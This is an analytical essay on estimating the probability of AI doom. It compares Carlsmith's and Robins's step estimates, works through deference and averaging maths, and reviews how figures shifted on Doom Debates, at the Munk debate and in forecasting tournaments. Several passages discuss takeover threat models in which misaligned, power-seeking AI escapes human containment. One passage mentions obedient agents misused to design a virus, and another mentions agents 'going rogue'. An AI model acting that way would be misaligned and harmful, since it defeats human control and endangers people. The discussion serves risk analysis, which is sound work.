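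*Probing the Improbable* recommends that one team make the estimate and a second team of devil's advocates attack it, with several rounds of criticism and revision. In Shapira's conversation with Robins, one person attacked an estimate the other had made in advance, and nobody redesigned the tree.

### Finding the step that people disagree about

Dividing the problem into steps can show why two people disagree, even when the estimates for each step are unreliable. It also lets researchers look for evidence on one claim at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) takes this approach with claims closely related to Carlsmith's premises, including the claim that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power.

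The probabilities a person gives to each step also determine how much their total should change with new evidence. Growiec and Prettner get about 20% from 50% for each of their four steps, but also from a combination in which powerful AI is certain to arrive and has only a 30% chance of taking over. Someone with the first set of estimates who learned that powerful AI was certain to arrive would double their total to 37.5%, while someone with the second set would not change theirs.

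Carlsmith's 2021 figures and Robins's 2026 figures are far apart, and grouping their steps shows where most of the gap comes from. The table leaves out the 9.3 points that Robins adds for a failure of peace, because Carlsmith did not consider that route.

| Part of the path | Carlsmith | Robins | Robins ÷ Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently powerful AI arrives | 65% | 93% | 1.4 |
| It has dangerous aims | 32% | 51% | 1.6 |
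| Humans fail to contain it, with disastrous results | 25% | 69% | 2.8 |
| All three | 5.1% | 32.9% | 6.4 |

The comparison is rough because the two men define their steps differently and Carlsmith allows until 2070, but they differ most on whether people could contain a misaligned system once it was loose. Robins's 32.9% would fall to 23% if he adopted only Carlsmith's view of timing, and to about 12% if he adopted only Carlsmith's view of containment.

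## Adjusting the number for what other people believe

Two people can agree on every step of the argument for doom and still publish very different figures, because one reports her inside view and the other lowers his to allow for people who are less worried. Geoffrey Hinton gave both kinds of figure in one answer in June 2024. He put the existential threat at more than 50%, then added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He instead gave 10–20% as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

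Since 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 20% is odds of 1 to 4, Hinton cut his odds at least fourfold to account for other people's opinions. He did not explain whose opinions he had counted or how he had weighted them. He later repeated the lower figure without mentioning that his own reasoning had taken him above 50%. TechSpot quotes him as agreeing with Elon Musk on a 10–20% chance that "these things will take over", which he called "just a wild guess".

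### Three multipliers

In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Liam Robins (2025) gives three reasons for lowering his inside-view estimate and attaches a number to each, so other people can check his adjustments.

| Reason for lowering the figure | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Earlier prophecies of doom have failed | 0.75 |
| Superforecasters think humanity will probably be fine | 0.2 |
| AI developers and top government officials seem to think so too | 0.6 |

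The 2.76% in the title comes from an early version of his Doom Train calculation. After he raised his inside view to 37.5%, the same multipliers gave:

0.375 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 0.034, or 3.38%

Robins called the multipliers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, and he had multiplied the probability. An inside view of 37.5% is odds of 0.6, so the calculation should have been:

0.6 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.054, or about 5.1%

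That figure follows from Robins's inputs, though he did not publish it. The error matters more for people with a higher inside view. One reader noticed that Robins's method could never produce a result above 9%, whatever probability came out of the Doom Train, because his three multipliers have a product of 0.09. Someone whose inside view was 99% would end at 8.9% by his method, but at 90% if the same multipliers were applied to the odds.

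Multiplying the factors also assumes that each reason adds something the others do not. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, so their low estimates probably already account for the failed prophecies. If they do, Robins should have dropped the 0.75 factor, which would have put his estimate at 6.7%.

On Doom Debates, Shapira objected that anyone could think of more factors, and offered the Earth's past mass extinctions as an example. Robins answered that these might be some evidence about the next thousand years but very little about one particular danger in the next twenty. That answers the example, but Robins still had no rule for when to stop adding factors. He admitted he had little trust in the result, and said that 95% error bars on his P(doom) would run from about one in a thousand to 80% or 90%.

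### Two ways to average

By August 2026 Robins thought his earlier method was "completely wrong". He dropped the first and third reasons and replaced the second with a weighted average. His inside view was now 42.22%, and a recent survey gave a superforecaster median of 0.88%. He gave the superforecasters 60% of the weight:

0.40 × 42.22% + 0.60 × 0.88% = 17.42%

Robins acknowledges that most of the rise from 3.38% came from the change of method. His new inside view contributed little, since the new method would have given 15.5% even with his old inside view of 37.5%. He also acknowledges that the 60% is largely arbitrary.

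He also mentions that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale, but doesn't work out the result. This method averages the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to raising each person's odds to the power of their weight and multiplying. Robins's odds are 0.731 and the superforecasters' are 0.00888, so:

0.731^0.4 × 0.00888^0.6 ≈ 0.052, or about 4.9%

With the same opinions and weights, his P(doom) would be less than a third of the one he published. If he had applied his factors to the odds in 2025 and averaged log-odds in 2026, his figure would have fallen from 5.1% to 4.9%, whereas his published figure rose fivefold.

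Forecasters use methods of this kind. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, takes the geometric mean of its members' probabilities, which multiplies them instead of adding them. For small probabilities, this is close to averaging log-odds. With Robins's weights, the geometric mean would be 4.1%.

The ordinary average suits someone who thinks that one side is right but doesn't know which. If Robins sees a 60% chance that the true risk is 0.88% and a 40% chance that it is 42.22%, then 17.42% is the correct answer. The drawback is that the result depends on whether he averages before or after accounting for new evidence. If new evidence tripled both his odds and the superforecasters' odds, averaging the new figures would give 29%, but tripling the odds of the old average would give 39%. Averaging log-odds gives the same answer in either order.

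However, averaging log-odds gives great influence to anyone who states a tiny number. If the superforecasters had said one in a million, the ordinary average would have fallen only to 16.9%, while the log-odds average would have dropped to about 0.02%. This is a serious weakness because many people cannot reliably tell one very small probability from another, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with the public showed. The ordinary average has the opposite weakness, because it barely changes when someone says one in a million instead of one in a hundred.

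The two figures that Robins averaged also refer to different events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the survey asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and the superforecasters' 0.88% is the probability of one by 2050. Robins's 42.22% is for doom, and he notes that killing a tenth of humanity is a much lower bar than extinction. The superforecasters' figure for extinction should therefore be lower. But many definitions of doom also include a permanent dictatorship or a loss of control that kills few people. The survey question leaves these outcomes out, and superforecasters might think them more likely. It is therefore unclear whether Robins should adjust the 0.88% up or down. The adjustment would make little difference with his method of averaging, though it could matter a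 great deal if he used log-odds.

### Whose opinion should count

Robins defers to superforecasters because, if anyone can predict the future, it should be people who have often done it before. But their record comes mostly from questions that could be settled within months or a few years. There is much less evidence about longer forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites one study of 25-year forecasts as the only encouraging exception.

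Superforecasters have also done badly on AI itself. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous mathematics question with a million-dollar prize) that year, and the blog counts this among their failures. Good forecasters usually start with the historical rate of similar events and adjust it slightly, which may work poorly in a field where the pace keeps changing.

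Some experts on forecasting see less of a problem. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong about 5% of the events she calls 95% certain. Progress on one AI task also tends to come with progress on others, so a long list of misses may reflect a single mistake about the speed of AI progress between 2022 and 2026.

Underestimating AI's abilities is also different from underestimating its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts for the chance of catastrophe by 2050 if progress to 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. Their median answers were 1% for slow progress and 5% for rapid progress. If superforecasters' estimate would rise by the same factor, correcting their view of the speed of progress would raise it from 0.88% to about 4.4% at most, still roughly a tenth of Robins's inside view. Superforecasters' past underestimates of AI progress are a good reason to expect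 powerful AI sooner than they do, but don't explain most of the gap between their estimate and Robins's.

The adjustment also depends on which superforecasters a person consults. In 2025 Robins relied on an average of 0.12% from a 2023 study. One reader of his post pointed out that the study had deliberately looked for forecasters sceptical about AI risk. Shapira countered with an estimate of 32% for an AI catastrophe, which he attributed to Samotsvety. Eli Lifland, one of that group's leaders, helped write *AI 2027*, so its members may not be typical either.

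Robins told Shapira he would trust superforecasters less if they disagreed about why doom was unlikely. He imagined a third of them expecting no AGI soon, another third expecting AI to be aligned by default, and the rest expecting engineers to succeed at aligning it. Suppose each group accepts the other two steps in the argument for doom. All of them would then reject the conclusion, although two-thirds of them accept each step. Someone who deferred to them on the conclusion would put doom near zero. Someone who deferred to them on each step separately would get:

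2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 30%

AI researchers know the systems better, and there are many more of them, but they disagree widely. Hanania, a commentator, describes a survey from December 2024 in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, half put it at 10% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He thinks outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that researchers don't have one on this question.

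Knowing how AI works does not guarantee good forecasts of its progress either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That now looks rather cautious. Most of the panel's forecasts also implied far less progress than AI company heads predict when they talk of imminent superintelligence, so deferring to experts can mean very different things depending on which experts one chooses.

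The table applies Robins's inside view and his 60% weight to three groups. The 2% comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Only the first 17.4% figure is Robins's own result, and the other averages are recalculations.

| Group given 60% of the weight | Its figure | Event | Ordinary average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.88% | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2050 | 17.4% | 4.9% |
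| AI experts surveyed by the institute | 2% | AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2024 | 10% | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | 22.9% | 19.1% |

The averaging method matters a lot when the other group's figure is below 1%, and much less when it is 10%. With the ordinary average, most of the result comes from Robins's own 42.22%, whichever group he chooses.

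The superforecasters' 0.88% may also reflect an assumption that governments will act, since their median forecast gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

### What company insiders know

People inside AI companies can see unreleased systems, and intelligence officials may see secret reports. In 2025 Robins argued that such people would notice the danger first, and that they were not suicidal. If Sam Altman really believed AI would kill him and his child, Robins wrote, "he would pull the plug". He took the companies' continued work as a sign that the risk was small or manageable.

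Readers challenged this at once. One self-described government official said that Robins greatly overestimated what top officials know about new risks, and would have ignored the point completely. Another quoted Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as calling the underlying risk "actually pretty high" and saying he had faith that humanity would rise to meet it. Shapira told Robins that secret knowledge soon loses its value, because the best-informed person in 2023 probably knew less about where AI was heading than an ordinary person did two years later.

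By 2026 Robins thought his argument had been "incredibly politically naive". An executive might believe in the danger and carry on because he thinks the benefits are worth it, or because a rival would build the system anyway. A few people in the industry would even accept AI replacing humanity. Officials might be silent only because they feared for their careers. Insiders were also no longer silent by July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior managers, signed a statement asking the US government to help slow progress across the industry.

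Robins responded by removing the factor of 0.6. This makes sense if insiders' behaviour was never informative, but the insiders' change of mind does not justify it. Anyone who took their calm as evidence of safety must also take their alarm as evidence of danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that insiders would stay calm in 90% of the cases where AI is safe and in 54% of the cases where it is dangerous, which gives a factor of 0.54 ÷ 0.90 = 0.6. They would then sound the alarm in 10% of the safe cases and 46% of the dangerous ones, so their alarm would have a factor of 4.6 and should raise P(doom) sharply.

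There is also a case for deferring to nobody. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves". If two people said there was an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, listeners would ask for their evidence before acting on it, and averaging the 80% with someone else's estimate would not supply that evidence.

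Robins answers this sort of objection by saying that people can reason their way confidently to something false. Someone who has convinced himself that vaccines are almost certainly dangerous should abandon that belief when he learns what the experts think. Shapira accepted the principle but doubted that it applied here. For an outsider, experts' agreement on an explanation is a better sign of knowledge than their agreement on a number. Vaccine experts broadly agree on how vaccines work, whereas Shapira's own guests reject doom for reasons that often contradict one another.

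### Past survival and failed prophecies

Robins based his first factor, 0.75, on a long series of mistaken predictions of humanity's end by religious prophets, people who feared overpopulation and people who expected nuclear war to kill everyone. He wrote that someone who assumes that "nothing ever happens" will be right far more often than wrong.

A selection effect weakens this argument. People will always find an unbroken record of survival, because nobody is left to observe an extinction. Robins mentioned this effect in 2025 but kept his factor. In 2026 he gave the effect as one of his reasons for dropping the factor.

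The selection effect alone, though, proves less than he suggests. In a well-known philosophical example, a prisoner survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, a very long record of survival may be some evidence that asteroids and volcanoes rarely wipe out a species like ours. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning goes.

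Shapira made a better objection, which does not depend on that dispute. He asked Robins to compare a world in which humanity dies out in 2027 with one in which it lasts for a very long time. Until 2027, people in both worlds would see the same thing, a humanity that had never gone extinct. As evidence about AI, past survival therefore has a Bayes factor of 1 and should not change the odds. Shapira added that a man sentenced to hang tomorrow can't take comfort from having woken up alive every day so far. Robins conceded that his factor was "not properly Bayesian reasoning", though he still wanted to include the point somewhere.

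The failed prophecies may still show that people are too easily persuaded by arguments for doom. That would be a reason to trust such arguments less, including one's own. How much less depends on which predictions are similar enough to count. In 2026 Robins counted only cases in which leading experts warned that their own field might cause extinction. Apart from AI, he found only nuclear weapons, and a single case cannot establish how often such experts are wrong.

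Data on smaller disasters can help get around the selection effect, because people survive to record them. Vasco Grilo, a reader of the 2025 post, argued from the distribution of yearly deaths in wars and epidemics that extinction is far less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. He asked why AI should be different when it would do much of its damage through war and disease. This reasonably challenges anyone who expects AI to make familiar disasters worse. It has less force against the fear of a superintelligence that wants humans out of the way, because such a system could seek out survivors, unlike an epidemic.

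### Counting the same opinion twice

Deference can also distort the figures others rely on. Suppose Anna's inside view is 50% and Ben's is 2%. Anna respects Ben and publishes the midpoint, 26%, while Ben publishes his 2% unchanged. A journalist who averages the two published figures gets 14%. She thinks she has treated them equally, but Ben's inside view gets three-quarters of the weight.

Averaging Hinton's 10–20% with the figures of people he knows would repeat her mistake. In Shapira's talk to video makers, one participant took his own 10–20% from Hinton and a survey, so he was also passing on the views of Hinton's acquaintances, perhaps without realising it. If a survey then asked for his estimate, it would count the same opinions twice.

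Robins's 60% weight for the superforecasters has a similar problem. Superforecasters can read surveys of AI researchers and warnings from people like Hinton, and many will have already factored these into their forecasts. If Robins added an adjustment for what researchers think, he would count the researchers' views twice. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to use AI systems to forecast catastrophic risks. Their forecasts may lead to the same double counting on a larger scale, because the systems learn from text that includes other people's published estimates.

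People who defer to one another can also reach agreement without learning anything new. If Anna and Ben both moved to the midpoint, each would say 26%, and a listener might mistake this for two independent judgements. If each gave the other's estimate 60% of the weight, as Robins gave the superforecasters, Anna would say 21% and Ben 31%, so Ben, the optimist, would now give a higher probability than Anna, the pessimist. Giving someone else's estimate more than half the weight makes sense only if you think they are the better judge, and Anna and Ben can't both be right about that.

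Publishing both the inside view and the adjusted figure, as Hinton did in 2024, avoids much of this problem, because other people can combine the inside views and decide how far to defer. Even inside views are not fully independent, since many people in these debates learned the argument from the same few writers. Robins, for example, worked out his 42.22% himself but used Shapira's list of claims.

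## How figures and audience votes move during a debate

Liam Robins raised his P(doom) from 3% to 8% on Doom Debates in July 2025 by changing how much he deferred to other people, not his view of AI. This is one of the few recorded cases where a guest gave a P(doom), heard an hour of argument against it and then gave another.

The table lists four well-documented cases. It measures each change in odds rather than percentage points.

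| Guest | First figure | Last figure | Odds multiplied by | What came before the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson, 2024 | Below 1% | Below 1% | No clear change | Two hours of debate on about ten topics |
| Liam Robins, July 2025 | 3% | 8% | 2.8 | A dispute over whose opinions should lower his figure |
| Destiny, February 2026 | Below 1% | 5% | At least 5 | An hour of argument, with the question repeated |
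| Noah Smith, December 2025 to March 2026 | About 1% | About 10% | 11 | Progress in AI agents between two appearances |

Only Robins's two figures clearly refer to the same event. Destiny's last answer covered a shorter period and fewer causes than his first. Smith's 1% was for the collapse of civilisation, while his 10% was for collapse or extinction.

### Robins and his three factors

Robins and Shapira argued longer about whether intelligence brings moral goodness than about any other stop on the Doom Train, but that argument didn't change the final figure. The episode's chapter list labels it Robins's "first major update", but he never used a number lower than his original 30% in the calculation. Even 15% would have raised his adjusted figure only from 3.4% to 3.8%.

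The whole increase came from the three factors by which he lowered his inside view to allow for failed prophecies, superforecasters and insiders. He weakened them to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7:

0.375 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.084

The factor for superforecasters mattered most. He raised it from 0.2 to 0.4, which doubled his P(doom), while the other two changes together added about a quarter.

Shapira had spent only about six minutes on superforecasters. He cited the 32% he attributed to Samotsvety and said that many of the very low forecasts dated from before ChatGPT. Robins had not heard the 32% figure before, and said he would want to read the source and would change his mind substantially if it held up. He doubled the factor before the hour was over, though he had not had a chance to read the source.

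They spent nearly three times as long on insiders, but that factor moved only from 0.6 to 0.7. Shapira's most effective move was reading out endorsements of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by former security officials. Robins said that one of them, from a former director at the White House National Security Council, shifted him towards doom. But publishers choose endorsements for their praise, so these quotations are weak evidence of what officials in general believe.

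During the same exchange, Robins offered to weaken the insider factor from 0.6 to 0.4, but this change would have lowered his P(doom) further. The slip shows how hard it is to revise such numbers aloud.

Shapira told Robins that going from 3% to 8% was like going from 50% to more than 90%. He was right to compare odds, but he overstated the change. Robins's odds rose by a factor of 2.8, which is equivalent to going from 50% to about 74%. Going from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by 9, which would have put Robins at about 22%.

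### Destiny's fourth answer

Shapira put some version of the question to Destiny four times. Destiny's first answer was less than 1%. Twenty minutes later, Shapira asked for the chance that an immoral, very powerful AI would disempower humanity within ten years, and Destiny again said it was probably below 1%. Forty-five minutes into the episode, Shapira asked why his P(doom) couldn't be a few percent over twenty years, and Destiny said he felt it was "still low". About fifteen minutes later, Shapira asked "one last time", and Destiny said he would "up it to five percent".

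It is unclear which argument raised Destiny's figure. By the third request he had already agreed that AI could far surpass human intelligence, that it could probably destroy humanity if it tried, and that intelligence does not guarantee human morality, but his number had not changed. Between the third and fourth requests they discussed whether a small disaster would frighten people into acting, whether a powerful AI could soon run on a laptop, and how easily a charming AI could manipulate people. The only reason he gave, that he hadn't yet seen an alarming event, explains why his figure was low but not why it rose.

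In his closing statement, he said that "conceptually" things were "still pretty much there", which suggests that his worldview had barely changed. He added that a serious hacking attack or a physically destructive event caused by AI would raise his P(doom) by twenty or thirty points almost at once.

This last remark makes the 5% look more reasonable. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities he expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Destiny had put the chance of a shocking AI incident in the next five to ten years at 15–25%. If one would take him from 5% to between 25% and 35%, those futures alone contribute:

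from 0.15 × 25% = 3.75% to 0.25 × 35% = 8.75%

His 5% falls in this range, unlike his opening answer. He may therefore have adjusted his number over the hour to match beliefs he already held. However, he had also said people would have a 90% chance of keeping AI under control after such an incident, which implies a smaller rise than twenty or thirty points. Both answers were quick guesses, and he told Shapira he was "vibing it".

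### Noah Smith between two appearances

Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, first appeared on the show in December 2025. He put extinction at 0.1%, and later said he would have put the collapse of civilisation at perhaps 1%. He returned in March 2026 with a figure of about 10%. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Shapira congratulated him on the change and tried to find out what had caused it.

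Smith's new worry was an obedient AI, which was different from Shapira's argument. In December the two had disagreed about whether a superintelligence would make itself good, or at least harmless, and Smith still thought one with its own aims was very unlikely to kill everyone. But he had watched coding agents carry out long tasks without straying from their instructions, and he now expected AI to become extremely capable and independent well before it had stable aims of its own. He compared such a system to a genie. In his main scenario, an angry teenager tells agents without working safeguards to design a deadly virus with a long incubation period, order it from a laboratory and have it sent to his home.

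Smith's and Shapira's numbers were therefore closer in March than in December, but the two still disagreed about the danger that worries Shapira most. Smith said that Yudkowsky's influence had raised P(doom) because talk of superintelligence made policymakers stop listening.

When Shapira asked what figure he would have given a year earlier, Smith said "probably about ten percent", and Shapira asked what had happened to the big update. Smith explained that he meant he would have said 10% if he had known then what he knew now about agents. His estimate had changed for at least two reasons. Agents had turned out more obedient than he expected, and he had previously focused on the scenarios that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made famous, neglecting the ones he found more realistic. He had also been reading other people's forecasts and talking to the economist Chad Jones, who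 now expected the dangerous uses of AI to arrive before the most beneficial ones.

The 10% figure has a weak basis. Smith asked several AI models, whose estimates started at about 1.5%, and "badgered" them with further considerations until the estimates reached 10% and stopped rising. Equal pressure in the other direction might have brought them well below 1.5%. He then looked at a 2023 study in which, as he recalled, forecasters clustered near zero and near 10%, and concluded that people had better act as if the second group was right. That is a sensible rule for taking precautions, but it isn't a reason to believe the second group's estimate.

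It is also unclear how far Smith's figure for extinction moved. He expected survivors in his 10% scenario but did not know whether they could rebuild. Shapira suggested 5% for permanent doom. Smith replied that he couldn't give a useful number, but Shapira still used the 5% later in the conversation.

The same news can raise one person's P(doom) and lower another's. Smith said that news of AI agents going rogue lowers his, because a disobedient agent might refuse a murderous order and because small incidents serve as warnings to society. Destiny said such news would raise his. Robins saw reasons in the following year's incidents both to raise and to lower an estimate. So when a guest's figure changes between appearances, the news from the months between can't explain the change unless he says how he interpreted it.

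### Guests who stayed where they were

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky about runaway AI progress in 2008. In 2024 he debated Shapira, who argued Yudkowsky's side, for two hours. Afterwards Shapira put his own P(doom) at around 50% and called Hanson's, which was still below 1%, "shockingly different".

In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, Shapira says that Hanson was among the guests he prepared for most thoroughly. He reread Hanson's work and held practice debates, arguing Hanson's side in one of them. The debate with Hanson covered topics including the timing of AGI, long-run economic growth, the role of culture in human intelligence and whether alignment is feasible. Even after this preparation, Shapira thought the debate had revealed some, but "by no means all", of their cruxes, the questions whose answers would change one of their minds.

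Timing was probably one crux of the disagreement between Shapira and Hanson. Shapira's impression was that Hanson, having watched earlier waves of excitement about AI fade, thought there was about a 50% chance of a century passing without superintelligence. Two hours of debate can clarify this disagreement but can hardly settle it, because much of the evidence will only emerge over the coming years.

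Another guest, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, had a P(doom) below 10% when he appeared in February 2026. According to Doom Debates, his case did not convince Shapira, though the two agreed on some policies, including the possible need for a global pause.

Hanson's result is typical. In the July 2025 conversation, Shapira said "I never changed the guest's mind", then made an exception for one guest, evidently Robins, whose episode had not yet come out and whose P(doom) had risen by five percentage points. He said there is usually "a zero point update".

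Shapira blames habits of debate. He says many guests defend their pride and avoid saying what would change their minds. His own method may also be partly responsible. By his account, more than half of what he says in a debate restates the guest's position, and it can take the full two hours to establish what that position is. Restating it is fair to the guest and useful to viewers, but leaves little time for a counterargument, let alone for the guest to think about it.

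Eneasz Brodski, one of the podcasters he was talking to, doubted that one conversation is ever enough to change someone's mind. Brodski had been religious, and he stopped believing only after months of returning to the arguments. If he is typical, a debate could change a guest's mind later but still be counted as a failure because the guest gave the same figure at the end of the show. Forecasters who argue for months may provide a better test of whether debate changes people's figures.

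Shapira has changed his view too. He credits David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, with persuading him to take more seriously the idea of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose economic power to AI. This made him more worried.

### Why the rises are hard to interpret

The guests who moved during a conversation had little invested in their first answer. Destiny said at the start that he had no strong position. Robins was a second-year student who described his number as very uncertain. Doom Debates' *Nobel Prizewinner SWAYED by My AI Doom Argument* (2025) presents a third case, Michael Levitt, who admitted he had not thought of Shapira's counterarguments before. The announcement calls this "EXTREMELY rare" but does not report how far his estimate moved. Hanson, by contrast, had been defending his position in public for sixteen years.

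Such people may be the most open to reason, or the easiest to pressure. Either way, they should move towards the host, who always argues for a high figure on this show. Robins wanted to hear from a firm believer in machine goodness before lowering his 30%, but nobody on the programme could take that role.

Courtesy may also have helped raise Robins's figure. When he announced his 8%, he told Shapira that "you can take some victory". Shapira had praised him several times for updating, and later said he probably held the show's record. Robins's gut feeling was about 5%, closer to where he began. Courtesy doesn't explain Smith's rise, because he spent much of his second appearance telling Shapira that his work was failing.

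The main difficulty is that nobody knows how much these people's answers would have changed without a debate. Paul Christiano says he might answer 33% one day and 66% another, which differ by a factor of about four in odds, more than Robins's change. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate varied with his mood across the same range as Smith's tenfold rise. If careful researchers vary this much on their own, a host who asks twice will often get two different numbers whatever he says in between. Guests who start near zero also have much more room to rise than to fall.

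Episode titles give viewers a filtered set of results. "Doubles", "Raises", "Shot Up 10x" and "SWAYED" all appear in the titles of episodes in which a guest moved towards Shapira. Someone who browses the titles could easily conclude that his argument usually works, though he says it usually doesn't.

### The Munk Debate

An audience vote seems to solve some of these problems because it includes many people who do not have to answer to the host. The best-known vote on AI risk took place in Toronto in June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series. The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it.

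At the start, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. The winner was the side that gained support during the debate, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though most of the audience still disagreed with them. Munk Debates (2023) reported that 3% of the audience changed their opinions, while the blog Global Nerdy reported a gain of 4%. These figures imply a closing vote of roughly 64% to 36% or 63% to 37%.

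The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* suspected that some people never did, and one wondered whether the change was within the margin of error. Different response rates alone could have produced the whole result. If nobody had changed their mind, but 80% of the motion's supporters and 90% of its opponents had sent the email, support would have fallen from 67% to 64%.

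Even with perfect voting, the rule favours the side that starts behind, because it has more people to win over. If each side had persuaded a tenth of the other's supporters, the closing vote for the motion would have been:

67% − (0.10 × 67%) + (0.10 × 33%) = 63.6%

That is almost exactly what the reports imply. The two teams could therefore have been equally persuasive. Votes could also have moved by much more than 3 percent, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the tally.

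Before the debate, 92% of the audience said they might change their minds, but one commenter concluded that most of them hadn't. Another sided with LeCun and Mitchell but still moved somewhat towards Bengio, mainly because LeCun and Mitchell made only points he already knew and agreed with. This is reasonable, because a listener who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to move when he hears it again. The side with the stronger case can therefore lose support if its arguments are familiar and the other side's are new.

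### What a vote can hide

A vote on a motion doesn't show how likely the voter thinks catastrophe is. "Poses an existential threat" sets no minimum probability, so one voter might support the motion at a 1% risk while another would want 30%. One commenter on the LessWrong post answered yes when asked whether AI research is an existential risk, then gave 0.01% as the upper end of his estimate. His P(doom) was no higher than LeCun's, but he would presumably have voted with Bengio. Another commenter advised future speakers for the motion to tell the audience at the start that they only have to clear a low bar, which might win votes without changing anyone's estimate of the danger.

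Estimates can also change while votes stay almost the same. At the 2026 Harvard event, the physicist Greg Kestin and the main speaker, Nate Soares, asked the audience for both. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, yet a third of the same people raised their probability of extinction or severe disempowerment.

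The event was a talk of about 13 minutes, followed by 35 minutes of conversation and a short audience Q&A. Kestin put counterarguments to Soares, for example that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing, but no opponent argued the other side. The audience's views shifted less than the median's rise from 50% to 70% suggests. People chose from seven broad ranges, so the median could jump twenty points when a few people crossed 60%. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

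Kestin and Soares compared each person's two answers, so their result, unlike the Munk tally, could not change just because different people voted. They had both answers from 89 people in an audience of about 180. Forty others completed only the first survey. If people who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to leave or skip the second survey, the results overstate his effect. The answers were anonymous, but Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may still have felt some pressure to report a higher risk after Soares spoke.

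Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the fifteen people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to establish a trend. The two groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up. Similarly, the guests who changed their estimates on Doom Debates were those who knew the arguments least well.

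Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as evidence that people really changed their minds. But newcomers are the least able to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one, so their confidence could have risen similarly if Soares had been wrong.

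## What months of structured argument did to the estimates

A guest on Doom Debates has an hour or two to reconsider his estimate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave 169 people four months to reconsider theirs and rewarded them for persuasive arguments, but neither side persuaded the other much. The following spring it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, had them argue for eight weeks, and asked what evidence would change their minds.

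### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Only some of the experts worked on AI, and the rest specialised in other dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate biological risks, reports that the tournament had 59 questions and that people typically spent dozens of hours on it.

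Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. Later they moved to mixed teams, and in the last stage they could read another team's reasoning and revise their forecasts again.

The institute rewarded accuracy on questions that would be settled within a few years. Forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so on distant questions it asked people to predict what other participants would say. It also rewarded written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. These rules gave participants a reason to learn what the other side believed, but less reason to adopt it. A superforecaster could earn credit for correctly predicting the experts' answer without changing his own estimate.

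The groups' medians for AI were still far apart:

| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' odds ÷ superforecasters' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 6.3 |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 |

Catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means that 5,000 or fewer people remain, according to the blog post *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023).

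Dividing the second row by the first suggests that experts gave an AI catastrophe about a 25% chance of ending in extinction, and superforecasters about 18%. This is only a rough guide because the medians come from separate questions, but the groups seem to have disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about whether anyone would survive one.

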